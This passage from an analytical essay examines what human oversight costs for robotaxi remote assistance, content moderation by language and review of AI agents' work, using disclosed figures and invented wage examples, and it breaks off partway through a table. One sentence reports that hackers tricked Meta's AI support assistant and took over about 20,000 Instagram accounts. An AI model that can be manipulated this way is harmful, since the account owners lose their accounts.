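These savings are smaller if workers can't all answer the same requests. Waymo sends each request only to agents with the right certification. If the 3,000-car fleet split its work evenly between two separate teams, it would need about 64 workers instead of 60. With the same split, a 30-car fleet would need four instead of two to keep the chance of waiting at 10 percent or less. Specialisation therefore raises staffing costs by a much larger proportion for a small operator than for a large one.

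### What Waymo disclosed and what the companies withheld

In February 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. Its 3,000 cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, close to the 50 in the table, and about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. At the hypothetical American pay rate, the agents would cost about 84 cents a ride. The actual cost is probably lower because many of them work in the Philippines. Keeping a person in all 3,000 cars around the clock would cost about $36 a ride.

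The 1.8 minutes is the time Waymo pays for, and the cars probably receive much less help than that. It includes time agents spend waiting for requests and the work of a specialist team that handles crashes, police and towing. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the software also resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The ratio of 43 cars per agent therefore shows how Waymo staffs its centres, not how often a car needs a person.

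Senator Edward Markey had asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote workers intervene. All seven refused to say, according to his office. Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, although the figures in the same letter are enough to calculate an average. Waymo argued that detailed numbers would help competitors judge its technical progress. They probably would, but a regulator needs the same numbers to judge whether a centre has enough staff.

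The investigation also found that, of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote workers abroad, and only Waymo had a substantial share of remote workers without an American driving licence. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and no federal standard limits them. Every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that after a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

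So remote workers can cause errors as well as prevent them. One incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, and nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate without knowing how many times remote workers intervene.

### Ratios in China

Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was on track to have one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of 2025. In March 2026, he said on the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that remote assistants had become more efficient, but he gave no new ratio.

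Each of Pony.ai's newest cars completed about 23 rides a day in Guangzhou. If the ratio refers to assistants on duty, one position covered about 690 rides a day, or 2.1 staff minutes per ride. This is close to Waymo's 1.8 minutes, even though the companies work in different countries with different software.

Pony.ai could not have afforded a person in every car. In February 2026, its cars in Shenzhen each brought in an average of 338 yuan (about $50) a day, which also had to cover the vehicle, electricity and insurance. Keeping a monitor in each car around the clock would have meant paying several people from that sum. A remote assistant covering 30 cars, by contrast, can be paid from their combined revenue of about 10,000 yuan a day.

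Goldman Sachs estimates a much lower ratio of six vehicles per remote worker across the industry, which could rise to 26 by 2035, according to Wong in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. The difference may come partly from counting employees rather than positions. If Waymo needs five employees to keep each position staffed, its 70 positions take about 350 people. That is 8.6 cars per employee, which is much closer to Goldman's estimate than 43 cars per position.

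### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the ride. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor, at first with staff following in another car. A trailing car costs more than a monitor because it requires a second vehicle as well as someone to drive it. Tesla could use this arrangement to test cars without a monitor inside, but could not run a profitable taxi service that way.

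Tesla's remote workers in Austin and Palo Alto usually give advice, but they may take control as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is almost stationary, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Tesla's letter, this can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. A worker who is driving can't help anyone else, but moving a car to the kerb takes much less time than driving a whole trip. Brief remote driving therefore adds little to the workload as long as few cars need it at once.

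### When many cars need help at once

The staffing formula assumes that each car needs help independently of the others. But a storm, a power cut or a software fault can affect hundreds of cars at once, and the reserve staff for ordinary busy periods are then far too few.

Daw and colleagues give a way to estimate the difference. If requests arrive in groups of n instead of singly, the reserve must be about √((n + 1)/2) times as large. With groups of 20, the fleet of 3,000 cars would need a reserve of about 32 workers instead of 10, for a total of 82. The average workload would be the same, so a company that looked only at the average would have too few staff. Adding more cars doesn't solve this, because an event that affects twice as many cars at once needs about twice as many workers.

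In September 2025, a hailstorm in Beijing made many of Pony.ai's cars pull over at the same time. One remote worker told Wong they had spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers still inside.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request for confirmation first. Waymo said afterwards that a backlog of these requests had left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

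Each of these requests was probably simple, but enough of them can still overwhelm a centre. If 500 cars each requested a 30-second check every three minutes, the checks would keep 83 agents busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This probably reduces congestion more cheaply than hiring dozens of agents for a rare event, but it leaves more decisions to the software in unusual conditions.

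The largest of these stoppages happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026). On 14 April, Chinese ministries issued a rectification order. Tighter licensing and safety requirements followed, threatening to slow the expansion of both Baidu and other companies. One operator's failure can therefore be expensive for competitors that had no say in how it staffed or designed its system.

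More remote staff might not have prevented a stoppage like the one in Wuhan. If 100 stalled cars each needed five minutes of advice, ten spare remote workers would take 50 minutes to help them all. If a fault prevented the cars from driving at all, someone would have to go to each one. A company can share remote workers between distant cities, but it needs recovery crews in each city.

When a robotaxi blocks a road, much of the harm falls on other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which robotaxis reduced their own crash risk by stopping but obstructed everyone else. In 2023, about ten stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

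Because this harm falls on people outside the company, companies have too little reason to prepare for sudden surges. The 22 extra workers in the example above would cost $5.5 million a year and would usually have nothing to do. An operator that counts only lost fares and annoyed passengers may reasonably decide not to hire them, even if they would be worth the money to the city.

Operators do have cheaper options. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can call in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. These measures should work well when demand builds up over an hour, but they help less in a sudden power cut, because the cars are already on the road.

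### Fewer workers for each car

The need for remote help has been falling. Waymo says improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, but about 6 percent by 2026. Pony.ai's workers told Wong that their cars now pass street-cleaning trucks and parked vehicles that used to trigger a request.

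If this continues, companies could eventually need almost no remote workers per car. For a fleet of 3,000, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Help needed per car per hour | Workers on duty | Cars per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 50 |
| 6 seconds | 9 | 333 |
| 0.6 seconds | 2 | 1,500 |

Even so, the company would have good reason to keep the last two workers. If each request takes a minute, a car that needs 0.6 seconds of help an hour would make one request every 100 hours. The fleet would send about 263,000 requests a year, and two positions would cost $500,000, or $1.90 per request. Sending someone to a stranded car would cost many times as much, and the car would earn nothing while it waited.

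Unlike the invoice firm's reviewers, remote workers at a robotaxi company don't have to search for problems, because the cars send them the cases that need attention. The company also benefits immediately when a stranded car starts moving again. This makes remote assistance much more stable than random checking, but only for problems the software can detect.

Firms also have little left to save by removing the remote workers. With the invented wages, removing a round-the-clock person from every Waymo car saves about $35 a ride after paying for remote agents. Closing the remote centres would save at most another 84 cents a ride, before the cost of dealing with stranded cars. Starsky also projected that most of the saving would come before the last human work disappeared.

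Fleet growth can also keep remote workers employed even as each car needs less help. Pony.ai's fleet roughly tripled between November 2025 and September 2026. If the help needed per car had fallen by two thirds in that time, the company would have needed about as many remote workers as before. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated and adapted by KrASIA, chief executive James Peng said the number of staff per vehicle would not rise significantly as the fleet grew. That prediction is modest, since pooling should reduce the number of remote workers per car, but Peng was also counting ground crews, whose work charging, cleaning and repairing cars grows with the fleet.

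Remote workers are also doing more customer service. They remind passengers to fasten seat belts, help people with luggage and calm those frightened by a driverless car. This work remains when the driving improves, so it can help pay for a centre that also answers requests from cars. However, workers who spend most of the day on passenger calls get less practice with difficult road scenes, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. A fully staffed centre could therefore become worse at supervising driving.

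Robotaxis are some of the best evidence so far that partial oversight can last in a competitive industry. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because some laws require remote oversight. Daw and colleagues noted that California required a remote operator for testing cars with nobody inside, and that five other states required remote operation systems by July 2019. Waymo probably doesn't keep 70 agents on duty just to comply, but the rules make it harder to know whether a company would ever close all its remote centres.

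The industry is also too young to show what will happen when competition is fiercest. Pony.ai says its cars cover their operating costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but Huxiu notes that this excludes research, head office and the cost of entering new cities. The company had an adjusted operating loss of 391 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026. According to Caixin, it expects to break even with 40,000 to 50,000 vehicles. A company with losses that large has more important costs to cut than the cost of its remote staff.

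Removing the person from the car may have been the right choice for the public as well. In its own comparison, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes across 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of remote workers from that of the software. But if it is even roughly right, putting a person back in every car would be a very expensive way to prevent the few serious crashes that remain.

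### Why small fleets pay more

In the first table, an operator with five cars pays ten times as much per car for remote staff as one with 3,000. The small operator's disadvantage grows as the software improves. If each car needs a minute of help once every 100 hours, five cars send about 438 requests a year. Staffing a single position around the clock costs about $570 per request, so the operator would probably do better to send someone to each stranded car. The large operator, with equally good software, pays $1.90 per request and keeps its remote centre open.

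Aurora has a similar problem with its trucks. Its remote specialists work 12-hour shifts and average three and a half days a week, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes four people, not counting leave. Aurora had 25 trucks in July 2026, so even if only one specialist is on duty at a time, it needs to employ one for about every six trucks.

May Mobility, a smaller robotaxi company, reduces this cost by staffing mainly during the day. Most of its remote workers work from 9:45 a.m. to 6:00 p.m., and an earlier shift starts at 7:45 a.m. The company avoids paying for a night shift, but driverless cars that depend on this team can't easily serve late-night riders.

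Backup centres are another fixed cost. Waymo has four sites and can transfer work between them, and Zoox keeps several, partly so that events like fire drills don't interrupt service. May Mobility and Motional each have one. A second site might make sense for a company with 3,000 cars, but it could double the staff of a company with 30 cars.

Training also makes expansion expensive. New remote workers at Pony.ai train for about a month, then typically spend another six months under one-to-one supervision. They have to learn local roads and pick-up points, and one trainee drew maps to memorise them. A company that enters a new city therefore can't immediately use all its existing staff there, even if they work in the same building.

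Small operators could share a remote centre. In the first table, ten separate fleets of 30 cars need 20 workers on duty in total, but together they would need nine, and the yearly cost per car would fall from $16,700 to $7,500. A legal limit on cars per worker would reduce this saving. Daw and colleagues describe start-ups, such as Designated Driver, Phantom Auto and Ottopia, that were developing remote services for other companies' vehicles in 2019. Workers at a shared centre would have to learn several companies' software. Competitors would also have to let the same contractor see how often their cars need help, which they refuse to tell a senator.

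## Content moderation: human reviewers by language and by risk

Content moderation, the removal of social media posts that break the law or a platform's rules, should be one of the easiest places to keep partial oversight. A post can usually wait a few hours for a decision, it can go to any reviewer who understands it, and a platform can have people review only one post in a hundred or a thousand. The main obstacle is language, because someone who reads only German can't judge an insult in Estonian.

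### Two thresholds

Software called a classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each post breaks a rule. It leaves up posts that score below a lower threshold, removes those that score above an upper one and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day in a widely spoken language. The classifier gives 970,000 of them a score below 0.2 and 8,000 a score above 0.9. The other 22,000 fall in between, with 6,000, 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 posts in successive bands of 0.1, starting at 0.2. A reviewer judges 400 posts in an eight-hour shift. A small language has a hundredth as many posts, with the same spread of scores. All these numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the scores are accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes.

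| Scores that people review | Share of posts | Shifts of work a day, large language | Shifts of work a day, small language | Extra wrong decisions per million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.2% | 55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.3% | 33 | 0.33 | 1,950 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7% | 18 | 0.18 | 3,850 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2% | 5 | 0.05 | 5,900 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 6,800 |

A small change in either threshold changes the workload only slightly. A slightly better classifier also reduces the workload slightly, because it scores more posts near 0 or 1 and leaves fewer in the middle. In the large language, the platform can reduce its staff almost in proportion to the workload, so it has no incentive to move to a corner solution. Each review costs about 57 cents at the invented wage of $50,000 a year used earlier.

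Posts in the small language fill about half a shift a day, but keeping a reviewer on duty at all hours still costs $250,000 a year. That comes to $3.11 per review with the widest band and $9.78 if people review only posts scored from 0.4 to 0.7.

Real platforms use more than the score to choose posts for review. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software also selects posts by how severe the possible harm is and how fast the post is spreading, and users report others. Meta also needs people to test the software. Before it lets a new classifier act, it logs what the classifier would have done and has reviewers check the results. It later audits random samples. So a platform that wants to know how well its software handles Estonian needs someone who reads Estonian, even if no Estonian post ever falls between the thresholds.

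### Which removals still need people

The Digital Services Act, an EU law passed in 2022, makes the largest platforms publish regular reports on their moderation, including the number of reviewers for each official EU language. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other items in the EU (not counting adverts and Marketplace listings), 81 percent of them automatically. Excluding spam, the automated share was 66 percent.

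| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.4 million | 77% | 46 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16 |

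Meta sends posts with nudity to a global pool of about 4,600 reviewers, who can judge them without knowing a particular language. Threats and insults depend on wording, and people, not software, still made most of those removals. This is a problem for small languages, because the posts that software handles worst are also the ones that the global pool can't review.

I wouldn't rely on the apparent evidence in the last column that people make better decisions than software. Someone who loses a harmless beach photo has a good reason to appeal, and a second reviewer may tend to agree with the first. Some of the restorations also come from appeals made in earlier months.

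Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the automated share of video removals worldwide was above 97 percent in the second quarter. Social Media Today also reports TikTok's claim that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. If that rate held in 2026, more than two million of the automated removals in the EU in the first half of the year were mistakes.

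These percentages don't measure how much work people do. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, and removals not made by software averaged about 13 per moderator per working day, so moderators must spend most of their time on posts they leave up, on appeals and on other checks.

*Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions from eight large platforms, found that software enforced the vast majority, but that platforms reported their decisions inconsistently. Because of this inconsistency, TikTok's 94 percent and Facebook's 81 percent may not mean that TikTok relies on software more than Facebook does. TikTok, YouTube and X had the most distinctive practices.

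### What a language team costs

A platform that wants people to review content in a language needs at least one competent reviewer for it, and about five to keep one on duty around the clock. Several other costs fall more heavily on a small team.

One is training. Platforms change their rules often, for instance when a new slur or scam appears, and somebody has to explain each change with examples in every language. Suppose each reviewer spends two hours a week on this. In the invented example, the large language needs about 92 employees, and training takes about 6 percent as much time as reviewing. The five employees in the small language review for only 31 hours a week between them, so their ten hours of training take about a third as much time as reviewing. New reviewers need more training, and at Meta those who judge whether a post is illegal get several weeks of it before they start.

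Psychological support is another cost. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, told Elton that the work included videos of terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. A moderator at Telus, an outsourcing firm that works for TikTok, lost two nights' sleep over a video of a parent abusing a child, according to TBIJ (2025), an investigative news organisation. Both TikTok and Meta require their contractors to support reviewers' well-being, and Meta's programme includes a 24-hour service. The number of counselling sessions grows with the number of reviewers, but the 24-hour service has to be in place even for a single reviewer.

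Outsourcing contracts can also set a minimum cost. An outsourcing firm that recruits Latvian speakers for a client may have no work for them if the client sends none the next month, so it has reason to ask for a guaranteed number of seats or hours. A platform that signs such a contract takes on an indivisible cost even though it employs no reviewers itself.

### Do small languages fall to zero?

If these costs decide staffing, firms should keep some reviewers for languages with many users as automation spreads, and have none for languages with few. The table shows the number of reviewers Meta had for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, and Facebook's monthly users in the main country for each language. The last column is the share of Facebook's automated actions on ordinary posts that Meta later reversed.

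| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main country | Automated actions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 9.7% |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 6.8% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 1.2 million | 5.9% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | Under 1 million | 6.4% |
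| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 3.4 million | 6.3% |

Only Irish has no reviewers at all, and nearly all Irish speakers also speak English, as do most Maltese speakers. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish experts* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok also had no moderators for these two languages in early 2024, when its total EU staff was still growing. Those gaps therefore came before the recent staff cuts, and a shortage of posts in Irish or Maltese may explain them as well as the cost of a reviewer does.

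Estonian and Latvian are better tests. Three people can't keep a reviewer on duty day and night, but Meta hasn't dropped them and seems to accept that some posts will wait until morning. On Facebook, the median time to act on a user's notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours, so a team that works only by day wouldn't look especially slow. A platform that gives up night cover can keep a small team for much less than the $250,000 in the example.

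Staffing also depends on more than the number of users. Slovenia and Latvia have about the same number of Facebook users, but Slovenian has four times as many reviewers as Latvian. Croatian has 56 reviewers, though Croatia has less than a tenth of Poland's users.

It is also hard to show that languages with few reviewers get worse decisions. Maltese has the highest reversal rate of all 24 languages, which suggests that they do, but the rates for Estonian and Irish are about a third of the rate for German. Meta calls the measure approximate, because posts can be restored for reasons other than a mistake, and some mistakes are never reversed. In a language with few reviewers, a low rate could mean that fewer mistakes were found.

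X, formerly Twitter, offers stronger support for the prediction. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded information from the company because its latest report showed almost 20 percent fewer moderators than in October 2023, and coverage of 7 EU languages instead of 11. Indivisible costs should produce this pattern, in which a firm drops some languages completely but keeps most of its moderators, although X had other reasons to moderate less.

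*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI did half of Meta's content review in June 2026 and that the company wanted to raise this to 90 percent by the end of the year. The target applies to review tasks, although the headline refers to staff. The human share would fall from 50 to 10 percent, a cut of four fifths. If Meta cut every language team in the 2025 report by that much, Danish and Finnish would keep between four and five reviewers each, Lithuanian and Slovenian would keep between two and three, and Estonian and Latvian would each have work for less than one person. The number of languages with too few reviewers for round-the-clock cover would rise from four to eight.

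### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

In July 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut 150 jobs in trust and safety, the department that includes moderation, and 15 in live streaming at its Berlin office, which had 400 employees. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) reports that the company aimed to make workflows more efficient and that AI or outside contractors would take over the work. Staff went on strike. Their union, ver.di, said TikTok was phasing out the whole trust and safety department, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews.

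These moderators worked on content in German, one of the largest languages in the EU, so the cost of keeping a language team can hardly explain the closure. Cheaper labour may explain part of it. The union ver.di said in a statement, published by The Left Berlin as *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), that working conditions at the contractors were significantly worse.

TikTok announced its London cuts in August 2025. The plan covered 439 jobs, according to *Concerns over TikTok's plans to cut content moderation jobs in UK* (Milmo, 2025). The company told a parliamentary committee that it wanted to "improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation (MLex, *TikTok defends plans to reduce content moderation staff in the UK*, 2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that this seemed to contradict the company's earlier evidence. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, warned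 that the cuts would put up to 30 million users at risk.

TikTok also said it would concentrate the work in fewer sites worldwide, according to Nation.Cymru, and Sky News understood that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London moderators. Each site needs its own managers, trainers and support staff, so a company can save these fixed costs by closing a site and moving its reviewing elsewhere. Fixed costs explain the closure of an office quite well, but in this case some of the human oversight remained.

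TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell by 41 percent, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 two years later. But the last figure was 64 higher than six months before, according to Social Media Today. TikTok seems to have stopped cutting for now, with thousands of moderation staff still in place.

### Meta's changes in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation vendors as it introduced more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Accenture is one of these vendors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's stated reasons were accuracy, speed and coverage. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas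 Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

If those results hold up, Meta would be right to replace many of the reviewers even if it could hire them by the minute. Replacing them would also spare people from watching some of the worst material on the internet, a benefit that a comparison of wages leaves out. But Meta chose which results to publish, and it gave no comparable figures for hate speech or bullying, where Facebook relied most on people in 2025.

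Automated systems can also repeat one failure many times. Hutchinson notes that hackers gained access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. That assistant handles account problems and doesn't moderate posts, but a moderation classifier could fail on a similar scale if spammers discovered a weakness in it.

According to Social Media Today, Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one, a drop of 23 percent. Meta still had human moderators, but it had not finished making cuts.

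### Separating cost from politics

A platform that decides to allow more speech needs fewer reviewers even if their cost hasn't changed. Meta made such a decision in January 2025, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes as a series of steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. But when Meta announced the vendor cuts in March 2026, it said its rules were not changing. The 2026 cuts are therefore better evidence about the cost and quality of human review than anything Meta did in early 2025.

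Even this distinction is unclear, because the earlier decision may still be reducing the work. Reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying fell by about 30 percent. Reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by 38 percent in the same period, but Meta could still have cut some reviewers simply because they had less to do, as a firm with only variable costs would.

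Firms may also cut reviewers who are worth their wages because they need the money for AI data centres. Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including some in its safety teams, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* connects the cuts with the company's AI ambitions.

At X, politics probably mattered more than cost. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, dismantled much of its safety staff and, as APC recounts, described moderation as "censorship". He was also cutting jobs across the company to save money. But an owner who thinks moderation is wrong would want less of it even if reviewers were free, so X's cuts alone are weak evidence about fixed costs. The loss of whole languages is better evidence, because politics doesn't obviously explain why X dropped those four and kept seven others.

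### What Article 20(6) requires

The Digital Services Act lets a platform automate its first decision on a post. If a user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers complaints from people whose posts the platform removed and people who reported a post that it left up. Small companies are exempt.

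Facebook users and advertisers made roughly 10.5 million complaints in the EU in the first half of 2025, including some about adverts on Instagram. Spending one minute on each would take about 176,000 hours, or 220 full-time employees over those six months, if each works 1,600 hours a year. At three minutes each, it would take 660 employees. Meta had about 7,900 reviewers for EU languages across both apps. Even if Instagram doubled the number of complaints, Meta could probably dismiss most of its reviewers and still comply.

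The legal minimum also falls as the software improves, because fewer mistakes should lead to fewer complaints. This decline is gradual in widely used languages, but in Latvian the platform still needs access to at least one person who can judge complaints, however few arrive. The Act doesn't explicitly require this person to read Latvian, but someone who couldn't understand the post seems unlikely to count as qualified to supervise the decision.

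Under a weaker reading of Article 20(6), which requires supervision, a platform might let software recommend an answer to each complaint and have a person approve the answers in bulk. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, compared with 9.2 hours for a notice of illegal content on Facebook. Meta says that people process all the notices. The difference doesn't prove that anyone approves answers without reading the complaints, but requiring a human signature can easily lead people to sign decisions they haven't reviewed.

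The right to complain corrects many decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the Act's first two years. Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned the platforms in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Euronews (2026) reported that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up alleged hate speech and overturned 70 percent. People probably pursue the cases they expect to win, so none of these figures is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

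The hate speech cases reveal a gap in the platforms' accuracy figures. Meta's reversal rate counts posts that software removed and Meta later restored, so it omits harmful posts that stay up. A platform could raise both thresholds, leave up more hate speech and report better accuracy. The harm would fall mainly on the people the posts attack, who may never see the posts or know that they can complain.

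### Sharing reviewers between platforms

An outsourcing firm can hire Estonian-speaking reviewers and divide their time among several clients, so no platform needs to employ its own. This is probably the best objection to the prediction about small languages. Meta says it uses outside companies to cover many time zones, languages and markets.

In the invented example, each platform has 0.55 shifts of work a day in the small language. Five platforms sharing one seat would have 2.75 shifts, enough to keep it busy for most of the day and night. The cost per review would fall from $3.11 to about 62 cents, only 5 cents more than in the large language. Posts would sometimes queue because reviewers would have little spare time, but an hour's delay matters less for a post than for a robotaxi blocking a junction.

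Real contractors face much the same obstacles as a shared robotaxi centre. A reviewer who serves five clients must learn five sets of changing rules, and competing platforms may insist on separate teams. If a contractor has to keep a separate Estonian-language team for each client, the clients can share managers and counsellors but not reviewers.

Machine translation may help more. A reviewer who reads an accurate translation can judge many Estonian posts without knowing the language, so the platform can send those posts to a large shared pool of reviewers. Kroet found that TikTok was already moving this way in 2024, when it reduced the number of English, French and German moderators and added moderators who work in no specific language. Translation is weakest on slang, irony and coded insults, which matter a lot in judging hate speech, but a platform could keep a few native speakers to review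 those posts during ordinary office hours.

Sharing also depends on having enough clients. Suppose Meta provides half of a contractor's Estonian work and the other four platforms provide the rest. If Meta leaves and the contractor keeps the same seat open, the others pay twice as much per review. Some of them may then leave too, and if only one client remained, it would have to pay for the whole seat. Meta's move away from vendors could therefore make human review in small languages more expensive for its competitors, even if their software hasn't improved.

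## AI agents: approving and checking their work

An AI agent is easier to interrupt than a truck or a robotaxi. An agent that is writing a program can stop halfway, wait an hour for an answer and carry on, and it leaves a record that someone can read the next day. A firm can therefore have a person approve each action, check the work at milestones, review the finished product, or audit a sample of finished work later. Checking later and less often costs much less, but it gives errors more time to do damage.

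### What each kind of check costs

Approving every action interrupts the reviewer constantly and leaves the agent idle while it waits for each answer. According to the AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, people who use its programming agent this way can't start a large task and walk away.

A person who checks an agent's work at milestones is interrupted less often but has to work out each time what the agent has done since the last check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm run several tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. Most found the agent's log long and repetitive, and one said that after missing something "it's hard for me to go back".

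A person who reviews only the finished product has to rebuild the context just once, but easily accepts a wrong result. In the same study, 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later gave 12 people a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error felt more confident than before. The studies are very small, but they suggest that a firm can make review cheaper without making it more accurate.

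An audit never makes the agent wait. Its drawback is that any damage has already happened.

The table compares the four methods for an agent that takes 60 actions to finish a task. The times are invented: 2 minutes for each approval, 10 for each milestone, 20 for a finished product and 30 for an audit. An audit is the longest single check because the auditor starts with no context.

| Method | Reviewer's time per task | Tasks one reviewer can cover in 8 hours | Reviewers needed for 40 tasks a day |
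|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 60 actions | 120 minutes | 4 | 10 |
| Check at three milestones | 30 minutes | 16 | 2.5 |
| Review the finished product | 20 minutes | 24 | 1.7 |
| Audit one finished task in ten | 3 minutes on average | 160 | 0.25 |

A reviewer who needs two minutes per approval can handle 240 requests in a full day, enough for four tasks. If the agents take on ten times as much work, they send 2,400 requests a day. One reviewer would leave 2,160 unanswered each day, and after five days the backlog would take another 45 working days to clear. To keep up alone, the reviewer would have to decide each request in 12 seconds. Hiring nine more people at the earlier wage of $50,000 would cost $450,000 a year. If the agents also worked through the night and couldn't wait for approval, the firm would need at least four reviewers on duty at all hours, or about 20 employees.

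Hiring more reviewers only postpones the overload if the agents' output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates that when the work to review grows by 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. Even permanently cutting that work by 95 percent delays it by only 11.4 years. To avoid the overload, the firm has to expand its review staff as fast as output grows or keep reducing the share that people review.

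The fractions in the last column are less of a problem for programming agents than for trucks, because the reviewer is often the programmer who gave the agent the task and has other work to do. Each check still takes a small fixed amount of time, because the programmer has to rebuild the context however little there is to read, so fewer, larger checks are more efficient.

### One check for a chain of steps

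*The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and either have a person check the result (augmentation) or pass the result straight to its next step (automation). A chain is a run of automated steps that ends with one human check.

A data scientist, for example, might define a business question by hand, then ask an AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report. The data scientist checks only the finished report, instead of checking after each of the three steps, and then presents it in person.

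If m is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check its last step, and q₁ to qₙ are the AI's chances of getting each step right, the expected human time for a chain is

m / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

If the AI gets any step wrong, the person rejects the result and the AI starts the chain again. Checking each step separately would instead take the person an average of m/q₁ + m/q₂ + … + m/qₙ, where m is the time per check and qᵢ is the AI's chance of getting step i right.

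Leaving a whole chain of steps to AI can save time even when a person would do one of the steps faster. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the AI is right 95 percent of the time on the first and third steps of a job but only 70 percent of the time on the second. A person could do the second step by hand in 12 minutes, while using AI for that step alone would take 14 minutes of human time. But if a person does it by hand, the first and third steps need separate checks, and the whole job takes 33 minutes. Leaving all three steps to the AI takes 16, because one check covers all three.

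The next table uses the formula to give the average number of checks needed to finish a longer job in which every step is equally reliable.

| Steps in the job | Check every step, AI 95% reliable | One check at the end, AI 95% reliable | Check every step, AI 99% reliable | One check at the end, AI 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
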